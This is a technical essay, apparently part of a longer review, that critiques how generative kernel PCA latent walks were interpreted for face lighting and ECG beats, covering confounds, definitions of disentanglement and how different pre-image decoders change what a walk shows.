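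The paper includes no such check for component 1, although one would have been easy. A photograph's average pixel value measures its brightness without any labels, so plotting that value against the first coordinate would have directly tested the interpretation of component 1. Oddly, the paper states this interpretation more firmly than its initial interpretation of component 2.

Component 1 could just as well stand for how frontal the light is as for brightness. Apart from some photographs without a light source, the lamp changed position but not intensity. A lamp at the side leaves much of the face in shadow, so the bright photographs in this collection are mostly the ones lit from the front. A walk from dark to bright can't separate the two readings, because both predict the same pictures.

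Earlier work on linear PCA supports the frontal interpretation. In *Analytic PCA Construction for Theoretical Analysis of Lighting Variability*, Ramamoorthi calculated which components linear PCA should find in images of a single matte object lit by a distant lamp from any direction. For a three-dimensional scan of a face, the first component corresponds roughly to frontal light (42 per cent of the variance), the second to side light (33 per cent), and the third to light from above or below (16 per cent). These results agree closely with other researchers' experiments on photographs of faces.

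Linear PCA, applied to a single face, gives something close to the two components Winant and colleagues describe. Their collection has many faces, which might change the result, but they did not run linear PCA on the same 1,720 photographs. Without that comparison, the face walks are not evidence that the kernel found anything a linear method would miss.

Ramamoorthi warns that components given such labels need not correspond to physical lighting conditions, because all the components after the first have negative as well as positive pixel values, and light can't be negative. This is easy to forget with generative kernel PCA, because the smoother's pictures all look like faces under some real light.

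### Did kernel PCA disentangle brightness from direction?

In the 2021 version of the paper, Winant and colleagues also call these two components disentangled, because you can't tell which side the lamp is on from how brightly a face is lit. They conclude that kernel PCA makes it possible to vary brightness and lighting direction separately when generating images, even though the two are correlated in the original data.

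Winant and colleagues also tracked the coordinates of one subject's photographs as the lamp's azimuth changed, with the lamp at face height. They describe the points as following "a more circular path" across both components. If component 2 alone represented the lamp's position, the points would lie along a straight line in that direction. The researchers explain that a lamp further to the side lights less of the face, so the overall brightness falls as well.

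A simple model shows that the path has to curve. Ho and Kriegman, in *On the Effect of Illumination and Face Recognition*, give the standard formula for a matte surface, in which the brightness of a point is

$$I = \rho \, \max(L \cdot n,\, 0),$$

where $\rho$ is the fraction of light that the surface reflects, $n$ is the direction in which it faces, and $L$ is the direction and strength of the light. Treat the face as the front half of an upright cylinder with the same $\rho$ everywhere, and put the lamp at azimuth $\theta$. A strip of the cylinder that faces the angle $\varphi$ then has the brightness $\max(0, \cos(\varphi - \theta))$. Adding up the whole image gives its total brightness $B$, and subtracting the half away from the lamp from the half nearer to it gives the difference $D$ between the two sides. For angles between 0 and 90 degrees, and as fractions of the total brightness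 under a frontal lamp, these are

$$B(\theta) = \frac{(\pi - \theta)\cos\theta + \sin\theta}{\pi}, \qquad D(\theta) = \frac{\theta\cos\theta + \sin\theta}{\pi},$$

with $\theta$ in radians.

| Azimuth of the lamp | Total brightness $B$ | Difference between the sides $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 30° | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| 45° | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| 60° | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| 90° | 0.32 | 0.32 |

If the lamp moves to the other side, $B$ stays the same and $D$ changes sign. Plotting $B$ against $D$ for all angles from −90 to 90 degrees therefore gives a symmetrical arch, which is roughly the kind of path Winant and colleagues observed.

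In this model, the paper's argument for disentanglement is correct but incomplete. The lamp's side cannot be inferred from the brightness, since each value of $B$ occurs equally often with the lamp on the left and on the right. For the same reason, the correlation between $B$ and $D$ is zero if the lamp positions are symmetrical. But the brightness does determine how far to the side the lamp is. If $B$ is 0.61, for example, the lamp is at 60 degrees to the left or the right.

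The usual definition of "disentangled" asks for more. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, start from the factors $c_1, \dots, c_n$ that generated the data and look at how each coordinate responds to each factor. The representation is disentangled if the matrix of derivatives

$$J_{jk} = \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial c_k}$$

is diagonal, possibly after reordering the coordinates, so that each factor changes exactly one coordinate. The factor that the photographers changed was the lamp's position. Changing the azimuth moves the first coordinate as well as the second, so its column in the matrix has at least two entries that are not zero. By this definition the claim fails, and the curved path is the evidence.

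Even if the intended factors are brightness and side rather than the angle, the collection hardly ever varies one without the other. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, discuss a similar case, an electrical circuit in which the resistance depends on the temperature and the voltage is the product of current and resistance. They describe the four quantities as "independently measurable, but not independently variable", because fixing two of them fixes the rest. Similarly, brightness and side in the cylinder model can both be measured in any image, but both depend on a single angle.

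The real collection is less rigid, because the lamp also moved up and down. A lamp high above the head leaves much of the face dark but lights both sides equally, and photographs taken this way fill part of the area under the arch. The area outside the arch stays empty, except for variation caused by differences in people's skin, because a lamp of fixed strength can't light one side strongly and still give the face its full brightness.

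The tool accepts any pair of coordinates, so an analyst can lower the brightness and keep the side fixed. The resulting picture is still an average of 45 photographs, all taken without dimming the lamp. Ho and Kriegman point out that the image of an object under two lamps is the sum of its images under each lamp alone. Averaging two photographs of the same person, one lit from the left and one from the right, therefore gives the image that two lamps at half strength would produce.

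On the cylinder, the average of the images at −90 and 90 degrees has a total brightness of 0.32 and no difference between the sides. A frontal lamp at 32 per cent of its strength gives the same two values. The images look completely different, though. With two side lamps the face is bright at the edges and dark in the middle, and with the weak frontal lamp it is bright in the middle and dark at the edges. A decoder that averages photographs from this collection can produce the first image easily but has no dimmed frontal light from which to make the second. (The photographs without a light source could darken an average, but they would do so by mixing in a different kind of light.)

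Part of the confusion may come from treating "uncorrelated" and "disentangled" as interchangeable. The introduction to Winant and colleagues' paper mentions them together as properties that make components easier to interpret. Kernel PCA always produces uncorrelated coordinates, so this is not a finding about faces.

Removing stronger kinds of dependence doesn't guarantee disentanglement either. *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) reports a test with three variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress images into a few latent coordinates and reconstruct the images from them. During training, the statistical dependence between the coordinates fell in all three, but a standard disentanglement score fluctuated and sometimes declined. This score is high when one coordinate carries far more information about a factor than any other does.

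Träuble and colleagues studied correlated factors in an experiment with 4,260 models. One of their datasets has computer-generated scenes in which larger objects tend to appear at particular viewing angles. Of the 180 models trained on strongly correlated versions of this dataset, they examined the one with the best disentanglement score. Two of its coordinates each changed both size and angle. One followed the main line of the correlation, and the other followed a perpendicular direction in which the data spread less. They found that a small number of labels was enough to correct such a model after training. Kernel PCA is a different method, but the same mixing could easily happen there, because principal components also follow the directions in which the data spread rather than the causes of that spread. The face database has labels for the lamp's angle, so a similar correction might work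 there.

In one sense, we can still reasonably treat the lamp's strength and position as two factors. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) characterises factors by how they act on the observed data, not by how they are distributed in a collection. Strengthening a lamp multiplies every pixel by the same number, whereas moving it sideways brightens one half of the face and darkens the other. A photographer could make either change alone, even if the two are correlated in the Yale photographs. But this doesn't show that kernel PCA gave each change its own component. The evidence supports only the smaller claim that the sign of the second coordinate indicates which side the lamp is on across a range of brightness levels.

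### From one person to another

Lighting has little to do with who is in a photograph. To see whether a walk could also change one person into another, Winant and colleagues used 130 photographs of two subjects and ran kernel PCA again with the same settings. They show three walks along component 4, each starting from an original photograph of one subject and ending at an original photograph of the other. The decoder produced only the pictures in between, nine in total across the three walks.

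Two of the walks change smoothly from one face to the other. The third, which the 2021 version added, does not, and the paper does not analyse why. The cause may be the setting of $S$ to 45, which was less than 3 per cent of the full collection but is 35 per cent of this one, so each picture averages over a much larger part of the data. The smooth walks are not strong evidence, since a simple cross-fade between two portraits is also smooth.

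The difference between the two people appears on the fourth component, whereas the difference between the two classes of digits appeared on the first. The paper does not interpret the first three components of this face subset, but Ramamoorthi's calculation suggests that they may capture frontal light, side light, and light from above or below. Pixel by pixel, the two people differ less from each other than one person does under two different lights.

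This is a familiar difficulty in face recognition. Ho and Kriegman illustrate it with four photographs of one person under different lights and four of different people under the same light. They compared the photographs by pixel-wise distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding pixels. Any two photographs of the different people were closer together than any two of the one person. Moses et al., in *Face Recognition*, also found that changes in lighting and viewpoint almost always outweighed changes of identity when they used several other ways of representing an image.

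### Why eyes are harder than lighting

Winant and colleagues use the failed interpolation to illustrate what they call a major limitation. Generative kernel PCA mostly captures features that span the whole image, such as lighting, and captures small details, such as eyes, poorly. They attribute this to the method's need for highly correlated inputs, which for faces means that the photographs must be aligned.

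The Gaussian kernel is one reason the leading components should mostly describe lighting. It depends on two images only through their squared distance, which is a sum over all the pixels, so a modest change in many pixels can count for more than a larger change in a few. Suppose a photograph has 168 × 192 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. Changing the lamp might alter half of the pixels by 0.2, which gives a squared distance of about 645. Replacing both eyes with another person's might alter 700 pixels by 0.3 each, which gives 63. At $\sigma^2 = 650$, the first change lowers the similarity to 0.61 and the second only to 0.95. Lighting therefore tends to produce more of the variance, and the leading components are those with the most variance.

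This kernel also doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours. Shuffling the pixels of all 1,720 photographs in the same way would leave every distance unchanged, along with the kernel matrix and the components. The kernel therefore treats an eye, which is a compact group of pixels, no differently from 700 pixels scattered across the face.

The smoother adds to this problem. Because lighting dominates the similarities, the 45 photographs most similar to a given position tend to share their lighting more than their identity. Averaging them preserves the shading on a cheek, which varies slowly across the image and looks much the same from person to person. But it blurs the edges of eyelids and the outlines of pupils, which are in slightly different places on different people. A walk along a lighting component can therefore look convincing even though the face in it doesn't belong to any one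 person. If a component did describe the shape of the eyes, averaging could hide much of the change.

Alignment matters for both steps. When the eyes are in the same place in every photograph, a given pixel shows roughly the same part of the face, so differences in its value reflect the lighting or the person. If one photograph is shifted down by the thickness of an eyebrow, its eyebrows no longer overlap with those in the others. Its distance from them grows even though neither the person nor the light has changed, and averaging it with another photograph produces double eyebrows. If enough photographs are shifted like this, leading components might describe the position of the head in the frame.

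People had already aligned the Yale photographs by hand. UCSD distributes a set of cropped images alongside the originals and states that the test images in the published experiments were "manually aligned, cropped, and then re-sized". Kernel PCA needs no labels, but its results on these faces still depend on human knowledge of where the eyes are. Ordinary snapshots would need the same preparation before a walk through them could show anything as orderly as a moving lamp.

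## What did the walks show on heartbeats?

Heartbeats are easier to align than faces because almost every beat contains a sharp spike. Winant and colleagues used this spike to line up 785 beats from ECGs, which record the voltage between electrodes on a patient's skin. The resulting pictures are harder to interpret than a tilted digit, because it takes medical training to know what a change in a heartbeat means.

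*TRACE* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two electrical processes in each beat. The first is depolarisation, when the heart muscle activates. The upper chambers (atria) activate first, producing a small bump called the P wave. The lower chambers (ventricles) follow, producing the QRS complex, whose upward peak is the R-wave. The second process is repolarisation, when the muscle recovers, producing the ST segment and the T wave.

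A paced beat starts with an electrical pulse from a pacemaker. If the pulse arrives in a ventricle, activation spreads through ordinary muscle instead of along the heart's fast conducting fibres, so the QRS complex is usually wider than normal and has a different shape.

### The MIT-BIH experiment

The beats come from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database. According to PhysioNet's *Introduction*, the database contains 48 half-hour excerpts from recordings that a Boston hospital made between 1975 and 1979. Two cardiologists labelled the beats independently and then settled their disagreements.

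Winant and colleagues took normal beats from records 101, 103, 105 and 106, and paced beats from records 102, 104, 107 and 217. They applied a fifth-order Butterworth bandpass filter to suppress drift below 1 Hz and noise above 60 Hz. They then extracted half a second around each R-wave, which is 180 voltages per beat at 360 readings per second. They used a Gaussian kernel with $\sigma^2 = 10$, ten components and $S = 10$.

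If the window is centred on the R-wave, it ends 0.25 seconds later, but at resting heart rates the T wave typically ends about 0.35 seconds after the R-wave. The window would then miss the end of the T wave, so no component in this experiment could represent the QT interval, which cardiologists routinely measure from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave.

Normal and paced beats occupy different regions in the scatter plots of the latent coordinates. The researchers made three walks, one along each of the first three components, and drew every generated beat in red over the starting beat in blue. The walks along components 1 and 2 start from a normal beat. The walk along component 3 starts from a paced beat, to see what kind of beat was in a region of the plot that lay apart from the rest.

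They don't report what kind it was. They also don't say what any of the three components represents, although they did for the digits and the faces. They write that the beats change smoothly along the walks, and that this would let a clinical expert understand "on what basis the paced beats are separated" and whether that basis has a physiological meaning. No clinician took part, and they didn't compare the components with any physiological measurement. The abstract still describes the result as an interpretable representation of ECG signals, but as with the faces, the smooth transitions are weak evidence for this.

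Measuring the width of the QRS complex would have helped a lot. A normal complex of 0.09 seconds spans about 32 readings and a paced one of 0.16 seconds about 58, so even a crude estimate would tell them apart. Plotting the width against the first coordinate for all 785 real beats would show whether component 1 is related to slow activation of the ventricles.

The separation probably doesn't depend much on the pacemaker's own pulse. PhysioNet warns that the original tapes reproduce these pulses too poorly for a program to recognise them by size and duration alone, and a 60 Hz cutoff flattens them further. The remaining signal is mostly the heart's response to the pulse, which is the part a cardiologist would care about.

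### Pacing or patients?

Each record comes from one patient, and no patient contributed beats to both classes, so any difference between the four paced patients and the other four could also separate the beats. The details below come from PhysioNet and the record notes in its *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database Directory*. The first four rows are the records that supplied normal beats.

| Record | Patient | Upper lead | Recorder | Took digoxin | Normal beats | Paced beats |
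|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | woman, 75 | II | E | no | 1,860 | 0 |
| 103 | man, age unknown | II | E | no | 2,082 | 0 |
| 105 | woman, 73 | II | G | yes | 2,526 | 0 |
| 106 | woman, 24 | II | E | no | 1,507 | 0 |
| 102 | woman, 84 | V5 | A | yes | 99 | 2,028 |
| 104 | woman, 66 | V5 | F | yes | 163 | 1,380 |
| 107 | man, 63 | II | A | yes | 0 | 2,078 |
| 217 | man, 65 | II | D | yes | 244 | 1,542 |

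The placement of the electrodes, called the lead, affects the height and shape of a beat. Patients 102 and 104 had surgical dressings where the electrodes for lead II would have gone, so the hospital used V5 for the upper signal instead. Winant and colleagues don't say which of the two signals they used. If they used the upper one, half of the paced patients and none of the others had a different electrode placement. The detached region on component 3 might just be the beats of these two patients. Colouring the points by record number would quickly show whether it is.

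All four paced patients also took digoxin, a heart drug that can make the ST segment sag, but only one of the other four did. The two classes' recordings came from different tape recorders, although this probably matters less because all the recorders were the same model.

Differences between patients can easily be as large as the effect of pacing. If a triangular spike stands in as a crude R-wave, doubling its width at the same height changes it by the same squared distance as making it 71 per cent taller at its original width. The Gaussian kernel depends only on that distance, so it rates both altered spikes as equally similar to the original. Voltages often vary this much with the electrodes' position and the patient's build, and the researchers mention no step to put all beats on the same scale.

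If a component reflected only differences between patients and put the eight of them in a random order, all four paced patients would be at the same end in 2 out of 70 cases, or about 3 per cent. The chance is higher with three components and scatter plots that allow slanted boundaries, but a clean separation still suggests that the paced patients have something in common. Pacing is the obvious candidate, since it is known to change the shape of a beat. The pictures are a more serious problem, because a walk from a normal beat to a paced one also goes from one patient to another, and the pictures don't show which changes are due to the pacemaker.

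Other researchers have faced the same difficulty. *Improving Disentangled Representation Learning with the Beta Bernoulli Process* (2019) lists the anatomy of the heart and chest, disease-related changes in the heart, and electrode position among the differences between people that affect an ECG. In its experiments, some latent factors represented this unwanted variation, and swapping them between two clinical ECGs also transferred the pacing artefact from one to the other. *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (2022) describes a network that separates patient-specific variation in the latent space from the location where an abnormal rhythm starts.

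The MIT-BIH data could be used to separate the effect of pacing from differences between patients. Three of the four pacemaker patients have normal beats in the same recording, 506 in total, because their pacemakers did not drive every beat. Within one recording, the person, the electrodes, the drugs and the tape recorder stay the same. These normal beats should lie among other patients' normal beats if component 1 represents pacing, or next to the same patient's paced beats if it represents the patient. A position in between would show roughly how much each contributes.

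A better design would fit kernel PCA to these three patients in the first place, with 99 normal and 99 paced beats from each. That makes 594 beats, not many fewer than the original 785, and knowing the patient would then reveal nothing about whether a beat was paced. (Record 217 is the least tidy of the three, because its unpaced rhythm is atrial fibrillation, in which the P wave is missing.)

The same recordings contain 982 fusion beats, in which the pacemaker activates part of the ventricles and the heart's own signal activates the rest. Their shape is between those of normal and paced beats. If the walk along component 1 follows the effect of pacing, these beats should have intermediate coordinates, and the pictures halfway along the walk should look like fusion beats.

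Fitting the components to six patients and projecting the other two onto them would be a weaker test. It would expose a component that only describes particular patients, but it would not distinguish the effect of pacing from, for example, the effect of digoxin.

### The autoencoder that came first

The experiment followed an earlier study, with similar preprocessing. In *Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoders for Explaining ECG Beat Embeddings*, Van Steenkiste, Deschrijver and Dhaene (2019) trained two neural networks, each with ten latent coordinates, on normal and paced beats from the same database. One was an ordinary autoencoder, and the other was a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with an adjustable penalty on the information in those coordinates.

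For each beat, a β-VAE computes a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $s_j$ for every coordinate $j$, and draws the coordinate's value at random from the normal distribution they define. Training minimises

$$\text{reconstruction error} + \beta \sum_{j=1}^{10} \tfrac12\left(\mu_j^2 + s_j^2 - \ln s_j^2 - 1\right).$$

The penalty on a coordinate is zero when $\mu_j = 0$ and $s_j = 1$ for every beat. The coordinate is then pure noise, and the decoder learns to ignore it. Raising $\beta$ therefore switches off every coordinate that doesn't improve the reconstruction enough to outweigh its penalty.

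Both networks separated the two types of beat. The autoencoder used all ten coordinates, while the β-VAE used only two. Changing a single coordinate of the autoencoder produced an unrecognisable beat, which Van Steenkiste and colleagues attribute to strong dependence between the coordinates. Changing one of the β-VAE's active coordinates from −2 to +2 produced a smooth series of plausible beats. The researchers conclude that the model is "no longer black-box".

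The two-page paper supports this with a single walk of five pictures. Its only quantitative result is the number of active coordinates, which measures how compact the representation is, not whether either coordinate means anything to a cardiologist. The patient problem also applies at least in part, since all the paced beats in the database come from the same four people.

This evidence does not show that kernel PCA improved on the β-VAE. The user set the number of kernel PCA components to ten, so that number can't be compared with the β-VAE's two. Winant and colleagues also did not measure whether kernel PCA separates the beats better or reconstructs them more accurately than the β-VAE.

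### Walks with clinical measurements

Later studies of autoencoders used far more patients and began to compare latent coordinates with standard measurements. Kuznetsov, Moskalenko and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Feature Generation in ECG Using a Variational Autoencoder*, had encoded one cardiac cycle in 25 features and reported that many could be interpreted. Two studies from 2025 quantify such interpretations.

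In *Deep representation learning of electrocardiogram reveals biological insights in cardiac phenotypes*, Yeung, van de Leur and colleagues (2025) adapted a β-VAE trained on 1.14 million ECGs to participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They computed 32 latent factors for 41,927 people, walked along each factor, and correlated the factors with clinical measurements. One factor had a correlation of 0.76 with the PR interval, the time from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex. Others correlated with heart rate (0.71), the QT interval (−0.70) and the duration of the QRS complex (−0.66). The signs are again arbitrary.

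The correlation with heart rate shows why a correlation alone is not enough to interpret a factor. The network received one representative beat per person, so it had no direct information about the time between beats. The factor may instead describe changes in the shape of a beat that accompany a faster heart rate, such as a shorter recovery.

Sieliwonczyk, Sau and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised feature extraction using deep learning empowers discovery of genetic determinants*, trained their own 20-factor model on 1,048,778 representative beats from 180,679 people. They walked along each factor from three standard deviations below its mean to three above, holding the others at their means. They also compared the factors with 11 standard ECG measurements in the UK Biobank. The highest correlations were again with the QT interval (0.78) and the PR interval (0.77), which the paper calls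 the "PQ interval". The factor most correlated with the PR interval accounts for about 59 per cent of its variance.

Only seven of the 20 factors had an absolute correlation above 0.3 with any of the measurements. Sieliwonczyk and colleagues take this as a sign that the other factors contain information the standard measurements miss. That is possible, but a factor that describes electrode placement would also correlate weakly with the measurements. The researchers also chose the penalty strength partly by looking at the walks, so the walks' tidy appearance is not independent evidence.

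Their genetic analysis is a better argument that at least some of the factors reflect something in the body, because a person's genes don't depend on where a nurse puts the electrodes. It found 65 regions of the genome associated with at least one factor, 27 of which had no significant association with the standard measurements in the same people. The genes they identified in these regions tend to be especially active in the heart. Genes also influence chest shape, but the analysis adjusted for height and body mass index.

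Yeung and colleagues used heart scans for a similar purpose. Together with age and sex, their factors explained 49 per cent of the variance in the mass of the left ventricle, but only 14 per cent for its ejection fraction, the share of blood it pumps out with each beat. Age and sex account for some of the 49 per cent. The factors still explained more of the variance than the standard ECG measurements did for every property of the heart they tested.

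These studies checked the coordinates of real recordings, as the Yale labels did for the lamp's position. Researchers can also check whether the decoded beats change as cardiologists would expect. Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, added a second network that links the latent factors to a label such as age. Changing the age and decoding the result gives a walk from a typical young person's beat to a typical old person's. Along this walk the PR interval lengthened and the QRS complex became lower and wider, which agrees with the published literature. A walk towards higher risk of death within five years showed wider QRS complexes, flattened or inverted T waves and vanishing P waves, which are known warning signs.

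The match is reassuring, but a walk may leave out much of what the ECG contains. Patlatzoglou and colleagues compared how well different models predicted the same labels from single representative beats. In the last two columns, 0.5 means chance performance and 1 means perfect performance.

| Model | Mean error in age | Sex | Death within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional network on the beats | 7.60 years | 0.93 | 0.84 |
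| Nonlinear network on the latent factors | 8.38 years | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear model on the latent factors | 10.04 years | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Model that produced the walks | 10.76 years | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The largest drop is between the second and third rows, where the latent factors are the same but the model can no longer combine them nonlinearly. Much of the information about age and sex is therefore in nonlinear combinations of factors, which walks along one factor at a time are likely to miss.

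Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee clinical meaning either. *ECG-InterpBench* (Duan, 2026) extracted features from six large ECG models and tested how well individual features matched 49 clinical measurements. The model whose features gave the best reconstruction was not the one whose features best matched the measurements.

Experts have judged counterfactuals, a related kind of explanation in which an ECG is altered so that a classifier would label it differently. *UniCoMTE* (2025) asked medical experts to rate, in a questionnaire, how clearly such examples showed the signs of an abnormal ECG, and they found some particularly clear and others unhelpful. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) reports interviews with three cardiology experts, whose first reactions were positive. Neither study used a latent walk, but the questionnaire would work just as well for the beats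 along a kernel principal component.

Jia and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a latent direction's name is accurate. They built an autoencoder with one pathway named for depolarisation and another for repolarisation. If the names were right, switching off the first should mainly change the QRS complex, and switching off the second should mainly change the ST segment and T wave. They measured the energy of the QRS and ST-T parts of the decoded signals for 2,013 test recordings.

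| Pathway switched off | Change in QRS energy | Change in ST–T energy |
|---|---|---|
| Depolarisation | −0.9 ± 3.1% | −0.4 ± 2.7% |
| Repolarisation | +7.3 ± 1.1% | +7.7 ± 1.3% |

Neither pathway acted selectively. The first had almost no effect on average, and the second changed both parts of the beat by about the same amount. The reconstructions were good (their correlation with the original signals was 0.905), so poor decoding is unlikely to explain this.

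Jia and colleagues argue that a claim such as "this direction is ischaemia" (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle) would need recordings of the same patients before and after an intervention, such as an operation to restore the blood supply. For pacing, the MIT-BIH database has included a few recordings of this kind since 1980. In records 102, 104 and 217, the pacemaker takes over and stops again within the same half hour.

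## How much of the picture comes from the decoder?

Winant and colleagues decoded all their walks with the kernel smoother, which averages real examples. Other decoders can turn the same positions into very different outputs.

The data set of −1, 0 and 1 is small enough to compare five decoders exactly. The walk starts at the mean of the mapped inputs and follows the first component, where the real examples have coordinates −0.707, 0 and 0.707.

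| First coordinate | Kernel smoother | Nearest-input search | Distance matching | Regression | Affine decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.354 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 0.707 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 1.414 | 0.67 | 0.94 | no output | 0.88 | 2.00 |
| 2.828 | 0.67 | 1.02 | no output | 0.07 | 4.00 |

Every column uses the same data, kernel and walk. With the smoother, an analyst would conclude that moving along the component changes nothing. With the affine decoder, the value grows steadily, and with regression it rises to about 1 and then falls towards 0.

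The four alternatives to the smoother are easiest to compare if we write the position as a weighted sum of mapped examples:

$$p = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma_i\, \phi(x_i), \qquad \gamma_i = \frac1N + \sum_j z_j \alpha_{ij} .$$

The weights always add up to 1, but unlike the smoother's weights, they can be negative. When the first coordinate is 0.707, the examples −1, 0 and 1 have weights −0.17, 0.33 and 0.83.

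### Searching for the nearest input

Mika and colleagues look for the input whose image in feature space is closest to $p$. With a Gaussian kernel,

$$\lVert \phi(x) - p\rVert^2 = 1 + \lVert p\rVert^2 - 2\sum_i \gamma_i\, k(x, x_i),$$

so the closest input is at the highest peak of $\sum_i \gamma_i k(x, x_i)$. This function has a bump at each example with a positive weight and a dip at each example with a negative one. Setting its derivative to zero gives

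$$x = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_i\, k(x, x_i)\, x_i}{\sum_i \gamma_i\, k(x, x_i)} .$$

The method puts a first guess into the right-hand side, takes the result as the next guess, and repeats this until the value settles.

If there are several peaks, the first guess determines which one the search finds. Halfway between the images of 1 and −1, for example, the peaks are at 0.81 and −0.81. Along a walk from 1 to −1, the output stays positive for a while and then jumps to a negative value. If each search starts from the previous output, the jump comes late, and a walk in the opposite direction jumps at a different place. An analyst could easily mistake such a jump for a boundary between two classes. The smoother and the affine decoder both return 0 at the halfway point.

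Kwok and Tsang add that the iteration is numerically unstable and that one has to try several first guesses. (The denominator can come close to zero when negative weights cancel positive ones.)

Far along a walk, the search settles on the input with the largest possible coordinate on the chosen component. For the three numbers, that input is 1.10, slightly outside the data.

### Matching distances

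Kwok and Tsang's own decoder needs no search. It measures how far $p$ is from each mapped example and converts these distances into distances between inputs. For a Gaussian kernel the conversion is

$$d_i^2 = -2\sigma^2 \ln\left(1 - \tfrac12 \lVert p - \phi(x_i)\rVert^2\right).$$

The decoder then finds the point that best fits the distances $d_i$, much as a satellite receiver works out its location. It uses the ten nearest examples and keeps its output within the flat surface that passes through them. The output can still lie outside the range of those examples, which is why the second row of the table has a value of 1.22.

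The logarithm exists only while $p$ is less than $\sqrt2$ away from the example, because no two inputs are further apart than that in the feature space. A walk eventually gets further than that from every example, and the decoder then gives no output, which is easy to notice. If the decoder uses all three examples as neighbours, this happens at a first coordinate of 0.73, just past the last example.

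### Learning the way back by regression

We know both the latent coordinates and the original input of every example, so a regression can learn to predict one from the other. Bakır, Weston and Schölkopf, in *Learning to Find Pre-Images*, proposed kernel ridge regression for this:

$$\hat x(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, \kappa(z, z_i).$$

Here $\kappa$ is a kernel that compares latent coordinates. Fitting adjusts the vectors $c_i$ to reproduce the examples, with a penalty that keeps the function smooth. In scikit-learn's *_kernel_pca.py*, $\kappa$ has the same form and bandwidth as the kernel used to find the components, and the formula has no constant term.

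With a Gaussian $\kappa$, every term shrinks to zero as the walk leaves the examples behind. The picture therefore fades to zero in every pixel, which is black for MNIST. The last row of the table shows this fading for a single number. The penalty also pulls outputs towards zero. The table uses no penalty, but with scikit-learn's default penalty of 1, the 0.96 in the second row would be 0.40. (The effect is this strong partly because there are only three examples.)

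Every position on a walk is a linear combination of mapped inputs. Bakır and colleagues warn that their method can fail for such combinations, which may be far from the training points.

They also ran a test that resembles a walk. They trained on every 20th of the 1,000 frames in a video of a head turning through 180 degrees, then generated the frames in between. These could be compared with the real frames, which is rarely possible for a walk. But the smoothness of the result is not independent evidence, because they chose the kernel widths and penalties so that the new frames "looked subjectively best".

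There are other ways besides regression to get a decoder from the data. Czaja and Ji (2026), in *Comparative Analysis in Pre-image Algorithms of Kernel PCA*, trained neural networks as decoders, and one of them reconstructed images better than the classical methods they tested. Gedon, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Invertible Kernel PCA with Random Fourier Features*, reversed an approximate feature map step by step. Part of that map has no inverse, so they carry the missing part over from the original input. This works for removing noise from a heartbeat, but a new position on a walk has no original input. One could reuse the missing part from the starting example, but then part of every picture would not depend on the walk.

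### The affine decoder

N'konzi and Klus derived their decoder from a basic property of kernels. The feature space can be treated as a space of functions in which taking the inner product with $\phi(x)$ evaluates a function at $x$:

$$\langle \phi(x), f\rangle = f(x).$$

They apply this to the functions that read off a single pixel. Let $\pi_m(x)$ be the brightness of pixel $m$ in image $x$. Its inner product with $\phi(x_i)$ is the brightness of that pixel in example $i$, so its inner product with $p$ is the weighted sum of those brightnesses. Doing this for every pixel gives a complete picture:

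$$\hat x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma_i\, x_i = \bar x + \sum_j z_j\, d_j, \qquad d_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_{ij}\, x_i .$$

The picture is now a weighted sum of the examples themselves, with the same weights that give the position as a sum of the mapped examples. For the three numbers −1, 0 and 1, a first coordinate of 0.707 gives $-0.17 \times (-1) + 0.33 \times 0 + 0.83 \times 1 = 1$. At twice that coordinate, the weights are −0.67, 0.33 and 1.33, and the output is 2.

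A walk along component $k$ changes only $z_k$, so

$$\hat x(t) = \hat x(0) + t\,\delta\, d_k .$$

Each step adds the same difference image $d_k$, whatever the starting example, so the walk is a straight line in pixel space, as in linear PCA. With a linear kernel, the two decoders are identical.

In the walks on digits, the smoother can show a stroke rotating, while the affine decoder can only brighten some pixels and darken others at a constant rate. The path in feature space is straight in both cases, so any bending of the path in pixel space comes from the decoder.

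The difference image $d_j$ summarises how the real examples change, on average, along component $j$. N'konzi and Klus show that no other affine decoder has a lower squared error on the training data. Because the latent coordinates are also uncorrelated, each pixel of $d_j$ is the slope of an ordinary regression of that pixel's value in the training data on coordinate $j$.

An average slope can be zero even when the component describes something important. For example, the second component of the three numbers separates 0 from −1 and 1, but $d_2 = 0$, so a walk along it shows no change.

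The nested circles have the same problem. The component that separates them gives every point on a circle the same weight, so the evenly spaced points cancel out in the sum. Without noise, only four components have a nonzero difference vector, and the one that separates the circles isn't among them. N'konzi and Klus recovered both circles well, but they decoded with all the components at once. A good reconstruction from all the components doesn't mean that a walk along any one of them will be informative.

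The affine decoder's output, like that of linear PCA, has no upper limit, and the values of 2 and 4 it produces are well outside the data. This can be useful because it shows that the walk has gone too far.

### Does the error bound cover the Gaussian kernel?

N'konzi and Klus give an upper bound on the difference between their output $\hat x$ and the nearest input $\hat y$ that a perfect search would find:

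$$\lVert \hat y - \hat x\rVert^2 \le \lVert \varepsilon\rVert^2 \sum_m \lVert \pi_m\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the remaining gap between $\phi(\hat y)$ and $p$ in feature space. The bound is useful only if each function $\pi_m$ belongs to the kernel's function space and so has a finite norm. This is true for the usual polynomial kernels, but not for the Gaussian kernel.

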